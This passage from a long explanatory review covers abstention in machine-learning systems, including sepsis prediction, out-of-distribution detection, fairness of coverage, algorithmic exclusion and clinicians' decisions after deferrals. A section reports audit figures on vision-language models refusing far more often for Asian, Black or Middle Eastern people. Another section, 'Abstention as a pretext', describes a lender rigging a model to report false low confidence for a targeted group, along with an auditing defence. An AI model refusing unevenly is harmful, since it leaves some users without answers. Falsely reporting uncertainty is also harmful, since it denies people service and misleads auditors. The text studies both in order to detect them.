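4. If the share is above 5% for either set, the system makes a prediction. Otherwise it marks the case "indeterminate".

Suppose each set has 1,000 members. If only 30 members of one set and 45 of the other are as unusual as a patient, she gets no prediction. If the second number were 80, she would get one.

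The developers chose the 5% cut-off, which limits how many predictions the system withholds for patients who resemble the reference sets. It doesn't determine how many unfamiliar patients the system will catch. That depends on whether their data look different from the reference sets, which nobody can know in advance.

In tests on records from two US health systems, COMPOSER withheld between 14% and 25% of its hourly predictions, far more than 5%. One likely reason is that the developers had filtered the reference sets by how much data was missing and how badly the model erred, so ordinary hospital records could fall outside them. The sets also came from the training data, so the rule checks whether a patient resembles training cases on which the model did well. This is weaker evidence than resemblance to cases in a separate trial.

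The system abstained about half as often on the hours when patients had sepsis as on the other hours, because the developers had built the sets to avoid missing sepsis. Typically, only about 1% of patients with sepsis got no prediction in any of the hours when they had it. Most patients who got no prediction in one hour could get one later, whereas a patient who fails an eligibility check usually gets none.

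Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low risk score. They suggest separating out the cases with a lot of missing data, so that staff could order more laboratory tests for them.

The hospitals in San Diego later put COMPOSER into use in two emergency departments. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, reported that 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% they would have expected without it. They compared periods before and after the change without randomising patients, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites. The figures combine all patients with sepsis, so we can't tell from them how those marked indeterminate fared.

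*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later system that treats unfamiliar cases differently from ambiguous ones. COMPOSER still rejects the unfamiliar cases. If a patient's risk score falls in a range where it is a poor guide to whether she has sepsis, a language model compares sepsis with other conditions that can look like it.

### Why detectors miss unfamiliar cases

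Detectors work well when unfamiliar inputs are nothing like the usual ones. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) tested a detector on 50 brain MRI scans and 50 other images (photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures), and it sorted 99% of them correctly. This is useful because irrelevant images do reach diagnostic software. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of chest X-rays that end up among retinal photographs. Ordinary diagnostic systems may still produce a probability for these X-rays. But the brain scan test included no CT scans of the brain or damaged MRI images, which would have been harder to tell apart from the usual scans.

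Patients from a group that the model was not trained on are harder still to recognise. *Trust Issues* (2020) left certain groups, such as patients with planned admissions, out of the training data from hospital records and checked whether various methods could recognise them as new. The methods succeeded only with newborns, whose measurements differed most from everyone else's. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023) notes that some detectors added to finished models had done worse than random guessing on medical records, because the models were overconfident.

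Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better versions of the usual methods won't solve the problem. Most detectors measure distance between a network's features, the internal numbers it computes from an image, and a network learns only the features that help with its own task. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to separate dogs from cats, so it computed similar features for both. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random familiar image 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

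The pigmentless melanoma could be missed in the same way. If a network has learned to recognise melanoma by its dark colour, its features may place a pale melanoma among the harmless pale marks. The classifier would then classify it as benign with high confidence, and the distance rule would find plenty of similar cases nearby. Goetz and colleagues warn that the classifier and the rule can fail together in this way.

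Even when the features contain the difference, the detector may not give it enough weight. Li and colleagues improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful features. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those features, and the best features for one kind of image made the detector worse at finding others.

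Detectors that use the model's confidence have different weaknesses. They can reject an ordinary image because it is ambiguous, and accept an unfamiliar one because the model is confident about it. When Li and colleagues set thresholds to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. More training data won't necessarily help. Ensembles and Bayesian methods flag cases on which plausible models disagree, but as the data grow, these models come to agree even on inputs unlike any in the data.

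An artefact's colour can also affect whether a detector finds it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) labelled artefacts, which are things in an image that don't belong there, by colour in 11,355 images. Detectors were generally better at finding a subtle artefact if it looked like the part of the image that the model uses for its prediction. The effect remained when the researchers changed the colours.

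One remedy is to train the detector on examples of what it should reject. For lung scans, *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) recommends using a separate detector for each problem that developers can foresee, such as a blood clot in the lung, and averaging several detectors when they can't foresee the problem. Li and colleagues found that this sort of training doesn't generalise far beyond the examples. They gave a classifier of keyboards and porcupines an "other" class, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to the original classes.

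Training a model to be uncertain on unusual images can also make it less accurate on images it would otherwise get right. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, this training lowered accuracy on familiar objects in altered images by more than ten percentage points. A hospital with a new scanner may be better off with a model that works on the new images than with one that rejects them all.

Choosing a detector from published results is also hard. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), the best detector changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) instead recommends leaving out groups of patients defined by inclusion and exclusion criteria and checking whether the detector flags them, and demonstrates this with intensive care records from Amsterdam. The check shows whether the detector can find the groups that a developer thought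 to leave out.

Even a correct flag gives the person who takes over little information about what makes the case unusual. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), detectors gave very similar scores to quite different kinds of unfamiliar image, so a clinician couldn't tell from the score alone whether to retake the photograph or suspect a rare disease.

A more basic limit is that these detectors use only the inputs. Lundström and Lindvall point out that the correct interpretation of the data can change while the data look the same. Two patients might have identical measurements but different illnesses, so a detector couldn't tell them apart. Somebody has to compare the model's predictions with the true answers for patients of that kind to discover that it fails on one of them.

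### Clusters with enough trial cases

A cluster rule uses those answers. It divides the trial cases into groups and allows predictions only in groups where the trial provides enough evidence:

1. Before looking at the model's errors, divide the trial cases into clusters, by traits such as age and pigment or with software that groups similar cases.
2. Count the cases and the errors in each cluster, and calculate the highest error rate that is still compatible with them.
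3. Allow predictions in a cluster only if this upper bound is below the highest error rate the hospital will tolerate.
4. Assign each new patient to a cluster, and abstain if the cluster failed the test or if no cluster fits.

The order matters because someone who already knew where the errors were could draw the clusters around them and make the rest look perfect.

If the model made no errors on the n trial cases in a cluster, the bound comes from the calculation that Geifman and El-Yaniv used to certify a threshold. At 95% confidence, it is

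p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model makes no errors on 12 cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 22%. With no errors on 300 cases, the bound is 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% takes 59 cases if the model makes no errors, and 93 if it makes one.

Now suppose the skin model made no errors in a trial of 1,200 cases, and the hospital divides them into clusters of equal size.

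| Number of clusters | Trial cases in each | 95% upper bound on the error rate in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 4 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 12 | 22% |

With a single cluster, the estimate is very precise, but it averages over patients who may have little in common. With 100 clusters, the patients in each are much more alike, but the trial can't rule out an error rate of 20% for any of them. If the hospital tolerates an error rate of up to 5%, it can use the same model, tested in the same trial, for everyone with 20 clusters and for no one with 100.

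A broad cluster can hide a group of cases that the model often gets wrong. Suppose 3 of the 300 cases in a cluster are marks without pigment, and the model errs on a quarter of all such marks. It has a 42% chance of getting all three right. The cluster might then pass with a bound of 1% on the error rate, and the hospital would use the model on patients with these marks, for whom it is wrong 25% of the time. If the hospital instead puts the three cases in their own cluster, the bound is 63% and the model abstains.

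The rule also excludes many patients for whom the model is good enough. If the model's true error rate in a cluster is 2%, well within the 5% limit, it has only a 30% chance of getting 59 cases in a row right. Larger samples would help because they leave room for a few errors, but a sparse cluster has too few patients to provide them. If 2% of patients belong to a cluster, an ordinary trial would have to recruit about 2,950 people to get 59 from that cluster.

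The hospital needs more cases to check for the errors that matter most. To put an upper limit on the share of melanomas that the model misses, the hospital needs 59 melanomas in the cluster, all correctly identified. If one suspicious mark in ten is a melanoma, it needs about 590 marks.

Testing many clusters also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. A model with a true error rate of 5% has nearly a 5% chance of passing the 59-case test. If its error rate is 5% in all 20 clusters, about one will pass on average. To be 95% confident in all 20 results together, the hospital would need 117 error-free cases in each cluster. Statisticians can reduce these numbers by using data from larger clusters to help estimate error rates in small ones, but this assumes that the model performs similarly across clusters, which the rule is supposed to check.

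The hospital or the regulator has to choose the tolerated error rate, the confidence level and the clusters. The choice of clusters is the least visible of the three, and it can determine whether a patient gets a prediction. If software forms the clusters from the network's features, they have the same weakness as a distance rule, because the pale melanoma would join the harmless pale marks. If people define the clusters, they may leave out the trait that matters, as they may with written criteria.

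### What clinicians want to know about the trial population

When a hospital doesn't enforce a similarity rule in software, clinicians must judge for themselves whether a patient is like those in the data. Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about the information clinicians need to do this. Most wanted to be able to compare their patient with the people in the model's training data. Clinicians asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered, and whom the developers had included and excluded.

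They also wanted to know how the patients were distributed across categories. One clinician wondered whether a model would still suit patients with stage N2 cancer if everyone in the data had been N1. Clinicians would need the number of cases and errors for each relevant group, because a model tested on 1,200 people may have been tested on only three who resemble the patient being treated. The participants asked mainly about training data, but the same breakdown of the trial data would be more useful because it would show how often the model was right for each group.

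The AI experts thought it safest for the software to block predictions outside the model's scope. The clinicians were divided. Some wanted to decide the scope themselves, and one argued that a 72-year-old may function better than some people in their sixties, so a strict age limit would exclude the wrong patients. Opinions on warnings on the screen were also mixed, because clinicians already see so many that they might not read them. The sample was small, and all the clinicians worked in academic hospitals or a specialised institute.

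The clinician's objection is fair if age is only a rough measure of health. But counting a fit 72-year-old as similar to the younger trial patients assumes that the model's accuracy depends on fitness rather than age. If the trial included no one over 70, it provides no evidence for that assumption.

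## Which people the system declines to assess

Under a similarity rule, no patient over 70 gets a prediction if the trial included nobody over 70. A confidence threshold need not exclude a whole group, but it can also withhold predictions from some groups more often than others. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, explain that models tend to be most uncertain about under-represented groups.

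A system may have little data about a group because the group is rare, like men with breast cancer, or because researchers left it out of their studies. Its members may also have little access to the services that create records. Someone who can't afford a doctor has few test results, and someone who has never had a loan has no repayment history. People who have moved often or changed their names may have plenty of records that nobody can link. Apart from rarity, these problems often result from poverty or discrimination, so the system may decline to assess people who were already getting worse service.

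Abstention can harm a group in two ways. Its members may get fewer predictions than other people, and the predictions they do get may be wrong more often. Either can happen without the other. A rule that excludes everyone over 70 gives them no predictions, so none can be wrong. A confidence threshold might accept as many cases from one group as from any other, but with more wrong predictions among them.

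### Confident errors

Suppose a model gets 40 of the 100 cases in a group right and 60 wrong. It is confident about 10 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. If the system keeps only the confident predictions, it answers 40 cases and gets 10 right, so its accuracy for the group falls from 40% to 25%.

Now add 900 other people. The model gets 810 of them right, 700 confidently, and 90 wrong, 20 confidently.

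| | Accuracy without abstention | Coverage with abstention | Accuracy on the cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group (100 cases) | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Everyone else (900 cases) | 90% | 80% | 97% |
| All cases | 85% | 76% | 93% |

Overall accuracy rises by eight percentage points with abstention, but this figure doesn't show what happens to the small group. The average guarantee of conformal prediction has the same limitation.

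This finding first appeared in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which used five datasets on which models were known to rely on misleading clues. One contained about 157,000 chest X-rays, and the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube. Hospitals most need to find these patients because they may be undiagnosed and untreated.

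In the other datasets, the models had to recognise hair colour (where the misleading clue was the person's gender), toxic comments (a mention of Christianity), waterbirds (the background of the photograph), and whether one sentence follows from another (negation words).

Jones and colleagues trained standard models and divided the cases into groups by the true answer and the clue. They then raised the confidence threshold step by step. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the results differed for the group on which each model was least accurate to begin with:

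- For hair colour, this group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more.
- For X-rays, waterbirds and toxic comments, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
- For pairs of sentences, it rose from 65% to 75% when the system answered half of all cases. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

Jones and colleagues also compared each system with a benchmark that ignores groups. The benchmark keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the system, but picks them at random from all the right and wrong answers the model would give without abstaining. In the invented example, the system keeps 710 of 850 right answers (84%) and 50 of 150 wrong ones (33%). Keeping the same shares within the small group would leave about 33 right answers and 20 wrong ones, raising the group's accuracy to about 63%. The example system instead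 lowers it to 25%. Jones and colleagues found that the real systems they tested did substantially worse than this benchmark on the worst group.

To explain the results, they combined confidence and correctness into one number, the margin. It equals the model's confidence if the prediction is right, and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A confidence threshold of 1 removes every prediction with a margin between −1 and 1, which leaves the two tails of the distribution:

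accuracy = right tail / (right tail + left tail)

Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model is right on 40% of the group. The centre of the curve is slightly below zero, so more of the curve lies far below zero than far above it. Accuracy falls to 32% at a threshold of 1 and to 23% at a threshold of 2. If the model is right on 90% of the group, the centre is well above zero, and a threshold of 1 raises accuracy to 98%.

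Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, raising the threshold increases a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and reduces it if it starts below. A group that starts above 50% can still fall further behind the others. If its curve has the same bell-like shape as everyone else's but lies further to the left, the group does no better than the benchmark that ignores groups at any threshold. The X-ray data roughly fit this description.

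The remedy they tested was to train the model with group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which minimises the error of whichever group has the highest error, whereas standard training minimises the average error. This made accuracy much more similar across groups before any abstention. Raising the threshold then consistently improved accuracy for the worst group, at close to the benchmark rate, although small gaps remained for waterbirds and X-rays.

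Group DRO requires developers to know the group of every training case. To use it for a sparse cluster, someone must already have recognised the cluster, and the model still has few cases to learn from. The results show that abstention can make a group's predictions worse when a model relies on a misleading clue, but because of the datasets chosen, they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

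### Coverage gaps in recent models

Jones and colleagues focused on accuracy and left the fairness of unequal coverage to later work. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) measured both in *The Margin Knows the Background*. They tested three vision-language models, which classify an image by scoring how well it matches a text description of each class. They set one threshold for all images so that each model would answer about 80% of them.

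One measure of confidence was the top class's lead over the runner-up. On the waterbird photographs, the system answered 13 to 22 percentage points less often for the group with the lowest coverage than for images overall. With OpenAI's CLIP model, the worst group's error rate was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the benchmark that ignores groups. When Sahoo and colleagues swapped the backgrounds, the lead changed, which suggests that it partly measures whether the bird and the background match.

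Using the top class's score alone reduced the coverage gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a different dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, it narrowed the gap for only two of the three models and raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Neither measure did clearly worse on that dataset than the benchmark that ignores groups, so the pattern Jones and colleagues found isn't universal. A developer has to check coverage and accuracy by group for each new use.

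Equal coverage alone is a poor target, because a system can achieve it by abstaining at random. Sahoo and colleagues therefore compared each measure with one that mixed random noise into the lead. For CLIP on the objects dataset, this noisy measure, with some amount of noise, did at least as well as the top score on both the coverage gap and the overall error rate.

Gaps can also arise when a model's confidence is too low for one group. Sargeant and colleagues point out that a model may be well calibrated for the whole population but badly calibrated within a group. If its confidence is 70% for a group on which it is right 90% of the time, a shared threshold will withhold many good predictions. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) shows a related effect of shared thresholds in diagnosis, not abstention. The share of patients wrongly flagged differed significantly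 by race in all 117 chest X-ray models tested, but only 40 differed significantly by race in how well they ranked sick patients above healthy ones.

A system can abstain at similar rates across groups defined by one trait but not by another. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports on models that predict how pupils will answer mathematics questions. The target abstention rate was 20%. The actual rate was 19–22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender, but it was 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The researchers attribute the difference between school years to harder questions for older pupils and don't consider it unfair.

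Systems may also decline for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. In *VISTA* (2026), an audit of vision-language models shown pictures of people, Qwen2-VL refused to answer 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. Its refusals were mostly disclaimers about not judging people by their appearance. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people, while the other four models hardly ever refused anyone. A safety measure can therefore leave some groups with fewer answers than others, even if the model would have answered equally well for everyone.

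### Algorithmic exclusion

Some people get no prediction because the system has too little information about them. The economist Catherine Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic exclusion*, uses the title's term for this failure and distinguishes it from algorithmic bias with a standard equation:

Y = Xβ + ε

To predict an outcome, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, a system combines the applicant's own data with weights that developers estimate from other people's data. Research on bias mostly concerns the weights, which may reflect past discrimination. Exclusion happens when part of the person's own data is missing. By this definition, a patient with a pigmentless melanoma isn't excluded, because her photograph is complete and there are too few examples of other patients like her. If the system abstains, however, the result for her is the same as if she were excluded.

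Tucker's examples of sparse data include Street Bump, an app that used the sensors in Boston drivers' phones to find potholes. Poorer households had fewer smartphones and less mobile data, so their neighbourhoods might have supplied fewer readings and received fewer repairs. The city dealt with this by having only its own staff collect the data.

Data can also be too fragmented to use. To combine records, a company needs something that identifies the same person in each, such as a name, address or phone number. Poor American households move often, sometimes into shelters or short-term housing, and phone companies reassign almost 35 million numbers a year. Tucker also mentions lending researchers who found more misspellings and missing addresses in Black borrowers' loan records, which made the records harder to match. She describes this evidence as anecdotal.

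The most detailed measurements are of data brokers, which collect information about people and sell profiles of them. In one study that Tucker describes, researchers asked 14 brokers to predict the age and gender of 35,000 people they had recruited. Half of the brokers had predictions for fewer than 550 people, and the best had them for about 14,000. A later paper, *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), reports five field tests with 15 brokers. According to a summary by Sapiezynski (2024), one of the researchers, better-off people were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one.

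These profiles mostly serve advertising, where a missing prediction may do a person little harm. The studies show that there is less data on poorer people, but not that these people got worse decisions as a result. Missing predictions are more serious in credit. According to American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was*, 2.7% of US adults had no credit record in 2020 and another 9.8% had a record but no score, about 32 million people in total.

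These people are hard to count. In a correction, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025) roughly halved its estimate of how many adults had no credit record in 2010, and raised its estimate of how many had an unscored record by almost as much. Earlier CFPB reports had found that Black and Hispanic people and residents of low-income neighbourhoods were more likely to have no credit record or an unscored one.

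This is partly because mortgage payments usually count towards an American's credit score and rent payments don't. A tenant may pay on time for twenty years without creating any evidence that the score uses. Tucker (2025) reports in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* that Black households live in 8% of owner-occupied homes but 19% of rented ones. Tucker acknowledges that nobody knows how much rent data would improve the scores or reduce racial gaps, and that requiring it to be reported could raise rents.

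She proposes that laws on algorithmic fairness treat exclusion as a harm equal in importance to bias and discrimination. Her main argument is that audits usually examine the predictions a system makes. An audit of a lender might compare approval rates by race and find nothing wrong, because the system made no predictions for applicants without a credit history. A firm could improve its audit results by withholding predictions for people its system assesses poorly.

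Tucker would therefore require "representation audits", which identify people who may lack the data the system needs. She would also have credit agencies tell applicants which information was missing. She expects the cost to be modest, because a missing input is easy to detect and firms wouldn't have to collect new data. Her proposal doesn't cover what to do for the people an audit identifies.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) raises a similar worry about language models. It presents a method that trains a model to abstain on questions it was likely to get wrong, and warns that users who ask about minority cultures, or about topics tied to less widely used languages, might repeatedly be told there is not enough information. The paper doesn't measure this risk.

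### When no prediction is better

A person may be better off if a system makes no prediction about them, particularly if the system exists to find or penalise people. Tucker discusses software that helps US immigration authorities identify undocumented residents, and limits her proposal to predictions that improve a person's welfare. She also gives the historical example of Romani and Sinti people, whose unusual naming practices and frequent moves made them harder for the Nazis to identify, which saved many lives. Albert and Delano (2022), in an earlier paper also called *Algorithmic Exclusion*, argue that questions of inclusion depend on who benefits from the technology.

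In medicine, patients usually want an accurate prediction, but the one available may be inaccurate. In the invented clinic, predicting for everyone would have closed the coverage gap but caused 100 more errors in the sparse cluster. A coverage gap is therefore a reason to find out what happened to the people without predictions, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone was harmed.

Tucker recognises that counting missing predictions could encourage firms to issue poor ones, but replies that poor predictions would at least let auditors analyse what went wrong. This answer is reasonable for a credit score that the applicant can challenge before losing a loan, but weaker for a diagnosis that leads straight to treatment. Sargeant and colleagues prefer a compromise in which the decision-maker sees every uncertain prediction with a warning attached.

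### Groups that ordinary audits miss

An audit by sex, age and ethnicity will find a coverage gap only if the gap follows those categories. Suppose 2% of patients in every category have marks without pigment, and the skin system abstains on all of these patients. Coverage then falls by about the same amount in every category, so the audit finds no difference, even though patients with unpigmented marks never get a prediction.

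Differences between combinations of traits can cancel out in the same way. Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men. Coverage is 95% for younger women and older men, and 65% for older women and younger men. Average coverage is then 80% for women, men, younger patients and older patients, so an audit that checks sex and age separately would show no difference.

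*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports that GPT-5.4 refused 2.7% of 8,460 requests about dental X-rays, with no significant difference by the patient's stated race or sex. It refused more often when the image had no marked abnormality (14.2%) than when it showed impacted teeth (5.9%) or tooth decay (1.6%). The researchers varied race and sex only in the written prompt, so the test doesn't show whether refusals would differ between real groups of patients.

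*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticizes researchers for usually checking abstention methods for fairness only across broad protected groups, when abstention based on confidence falls disproportionately on small subgroups. However, auditing smaller groups soon leaves too few people in each to draw reliable conclusions.

Coverage is easier to audit than accuracy because a hospital can count abstentions without waiting for the true diagnoses. It could look for features that those cases have in common, including medical ones such as pigment, but only if someone recorded them.

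### Abstention as a pretext

An institution could also create uneven abstention on purpose. Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people a service while the model's accuracy stays high. For example, a lender that wants to avoid customers from a certain neighbourhood could use a model that predicts their repayments well but reports low confidence whenever one of them applies. The lender could then turn them away or delay them and blame the model's uncertainty. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this.

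In Rabanser's proposed defence, an auditor compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on a set of reference cases. If the model's confidence is 60% on applicants for whom it is right 95% of the time, the uncertainty is probably artificial. The lender might show the auditor one model and use another, so the defence also includes a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove that its results come from the audited model without revealing how the model works.

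The audit can't detect the manipulation if the reference cases include nobody from the neighbourhood, and a handful of people may not be enough. A mismatch also doesn't prove intent, since a model can be underconfident about a group because its developers calibrated it badly. Either way, the applicants are harmed and the lender can correct the confidence figures. The audit would not catch a lender whose model reports its uncertainty accurately but whose staff leave the deferred applications unread.

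## How people decide after the system has abstained

Researchers often estimate how well a model and a person will perform together without testing them as a pair. They collect the person's decisions on past cases, run the model on the same cases, and calculate what the error rate would have been if the model had decided some of them and the person the rest. The example of the invented clinic used the same shortcut in the version where clinicians kept their 15% error rate on the cluster.

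Learning that a system has abstained can affect how people decide. They may take it to mean that the case is difficult and look harder, or that the software found nothing wrong and relax. The calculation leaves this out, because it assumes that people will decide as if no system existed.

### A test with 259 clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these, or none, and each is treated differently.

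A model had scored 45 such patients for each condition, making 135 predictions in total. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the true diagnoses. The researchers used these diagnoses to pick 28 predictions for an abstaining system to hide. These were all of the model's wrong predictions and about three correct ones, since a real system would sometimes hide a correct prediction too.

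Each clinician diagnosed nine patients and chose their treatments, the first three without any model. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the same predictions, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the hidden ones. The second group first had to confirm that a deferral was not evidence for or against a condition. Three of the six patients had at least one of the 28 predictions.

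The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions with those 28 predictions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | No model | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
| Conditions missed, of those present | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| Conditions wrongly diagnosed, of those absent | 27% (14–45) | 43% (25–62) | 21% (10–37) |

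Accuracy fell by ten percentage points when clinicians saw incorrect predictions. Hiding those predictions restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, and the remaining difference from the baseline was not statistically significant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants seemed to benefit more than physicians, but the study was too small to test this.

The kinds of error changed more than the total. Missed diagnoses were 18% more common after a deferral than without a model (46% against 39%), although this could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by a statistically significant 35%, and the increase was largest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice.

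Suppose 100 conditions are present and another 100 are absent. Without the model, clinicians miss 39 and wrongly diagnose 27, a total of 66 errors. After a deferral, they miss 46 and wrongly diagnose 21, a total of 67. They distinguish present from absent conditions about as well as they do without the model, but they are more reluctant to diagnose. If a missed condition is five times as bad as a false diagnosis, the total penalty is 222 without the model and 251 after a deferral. If clinicians saw the model's wrong predictions instead, it would be 263. On these figures, hiding the wrong predictions is better than showing them but worse than having no model.

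Jabbour and colleagues suggest three explanations. Clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that a deferral didn't mean this. They may have given more weight to the conditions whose predictions were still visible, because those came to mind more easily. Or the deferral may have made the case seem harder and pushed them into slower, more analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians did rate these cases as slightly harder after a deferral. But if they had reasoned worse overall, they should have made more false diagnoses as well as missing more conditions, and false diagnoses did not increase. The first two explanations fit this pattern better.

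The other 107 predictions were all correct, and they raised clinicians' accuracy on those questions from 80% without the model to 86% with the abstaining one. If all 135 questions count equally, overall accuracy rises from about 77% to 81%. The accuracy gap between questions with and without predictions also grows, from 14 percentage points to 22. As in the invented clinic, most of the benefit goes to the cases that get predictions.

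The study has important limits. Clinicians read cases in an online survey instead of seeing patients. They all did the cases without a model first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference between that baseline and their later results. The comparison between shown and hidden predictions is more reliable because it was randomised.

The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would have to decide without them, so it would hide more correct predictions and show some wrong ones. The researchers chose the conditions because the model had made errors on them, whether or not the patients were unusual. The results therefore show how clinicians react to a deferral, but not how accurate clinicians are on rare cases.

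### The wording of the deferral

An earlier experiment, reported in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022), had a more encouraging result. The task was to say whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Many don't, because heat or wind can set the camera off. On past data, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Always choosing whichever of them was right would have given 99.4%, so combining them could have improved accuracy. The system deferred about 1% of photographs, those with scores in a range where the model was less reliable than people.

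The researchers showed 80 of the deferred photographs to 198 people recruited online. They chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half, which means guessing would also score 50%. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages.

| Message with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model has deferred | 61.9% |
| The model has deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |
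| No message | 58.4% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |

(The two approximate figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.)

Telling people only that the system had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. The researchers think participants expected a difficult picture and concentrated harder, but they didn't measure how long people spent on each picture.

Adding the prediction made people less accurate. When they saw only the prediction, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and fell by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. People already tended to answer correctly where the model was right, so a correct prediction could improve their accuracy less.

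This experiment bears on the compromise that Sargeant and colleagues prefer, in which people see uncertain predictions with a warning. People were about three points less accurate when they saw a prediction with a warning than when they saw only the warning. But the result depends on how often the model is right. If the gains and losses from seeing a prediction stayed the same, showing it without a warning would improve accuracy once the model was right on more than about 63% of the deferred photographs. Many systems abstain on cases where they would have been right more often than that.

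The deferral message helped people looking for animals but led to missed treatments in the hospital study. One difference is that the people looking for animals had a single question to answer, while the clinicians had three and could still see predictions for some of them. This fits the idea that the visible predictions drew attention away from the hidden ones. But the participants and tasks were also very different, so the comparison can't show whether that idea is right. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their results to hold for other datasets or for people with other levels of expertise. Two specialists who took the same survey did better with the deferral message, but responded somewhat differently to the predictions.

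Abstention can also change how people treat the predictions they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked people to make a series of personal finance decisions. Some got advice from an AI every time. Others got advice from an AI that abstained on randomly chosen decisions, and they knew that it advised selectively. The advice was equally good in both groups.

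When the AI sometimes abstained, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of its advice, while others tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase to abstention reducing the effort of repeatedly comparing advice with one's own judgement. In an exploratory analysis, the self-described experts also became more accurate.

If confident doctors reacted the same way, abstention would make them more willing to use good predictions. That would help the patients who get predictions and widen the gap between them and patients who don't, even if nobody's care got worse. However, the experiment measured how expert people felt, which may not match how expert they were.

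### Cases that are hard for both

In the study of respiratory failure, clinicians were less accurate on deferred cases than they were on average. Working without a model, they were right about 77% of the time overall, but only 66% on the conditions with hidden predictions. The same pattern appeared with the animal photographs. Without seeing the model's prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the deferred photographs that the model had classified correctly, and on 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing.

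*Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* provides a little evidence from surgery. It describes a model that predicts how much of a brain tumour surgeons will be able to remove. The cases on which the model was wrong and least confident were about as difficult for the human expert as for the model. In those cases, no single feature influenced the prediction much. The sample was very small. In a separate test on ten patients, the expert was right 53% of the time and the model 73%.

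Some of this overlap may come from errors in the reference diagnoses used as the correct answers. If a reference diagnosis is wrong, a correct model and a correct doctor will both be marked wrong. Choosing cases where the model was marked wrong therefore also picks out cases with faulty reference diagnoses, and makes people look less accurate on them than they are.

Deferral helps when the person does better than the model on the cases passed on, even if those cases are harder than average. People were right on 50.5% of the photographs the model had misclassified, which is barely better than chance, but the model had got all of those wrong. A real system can't identify its own errors so exactly, so it passes on a mixture of right and wrong predictions. On the mixture in this experiment, the model scored 50% and people about 60%.

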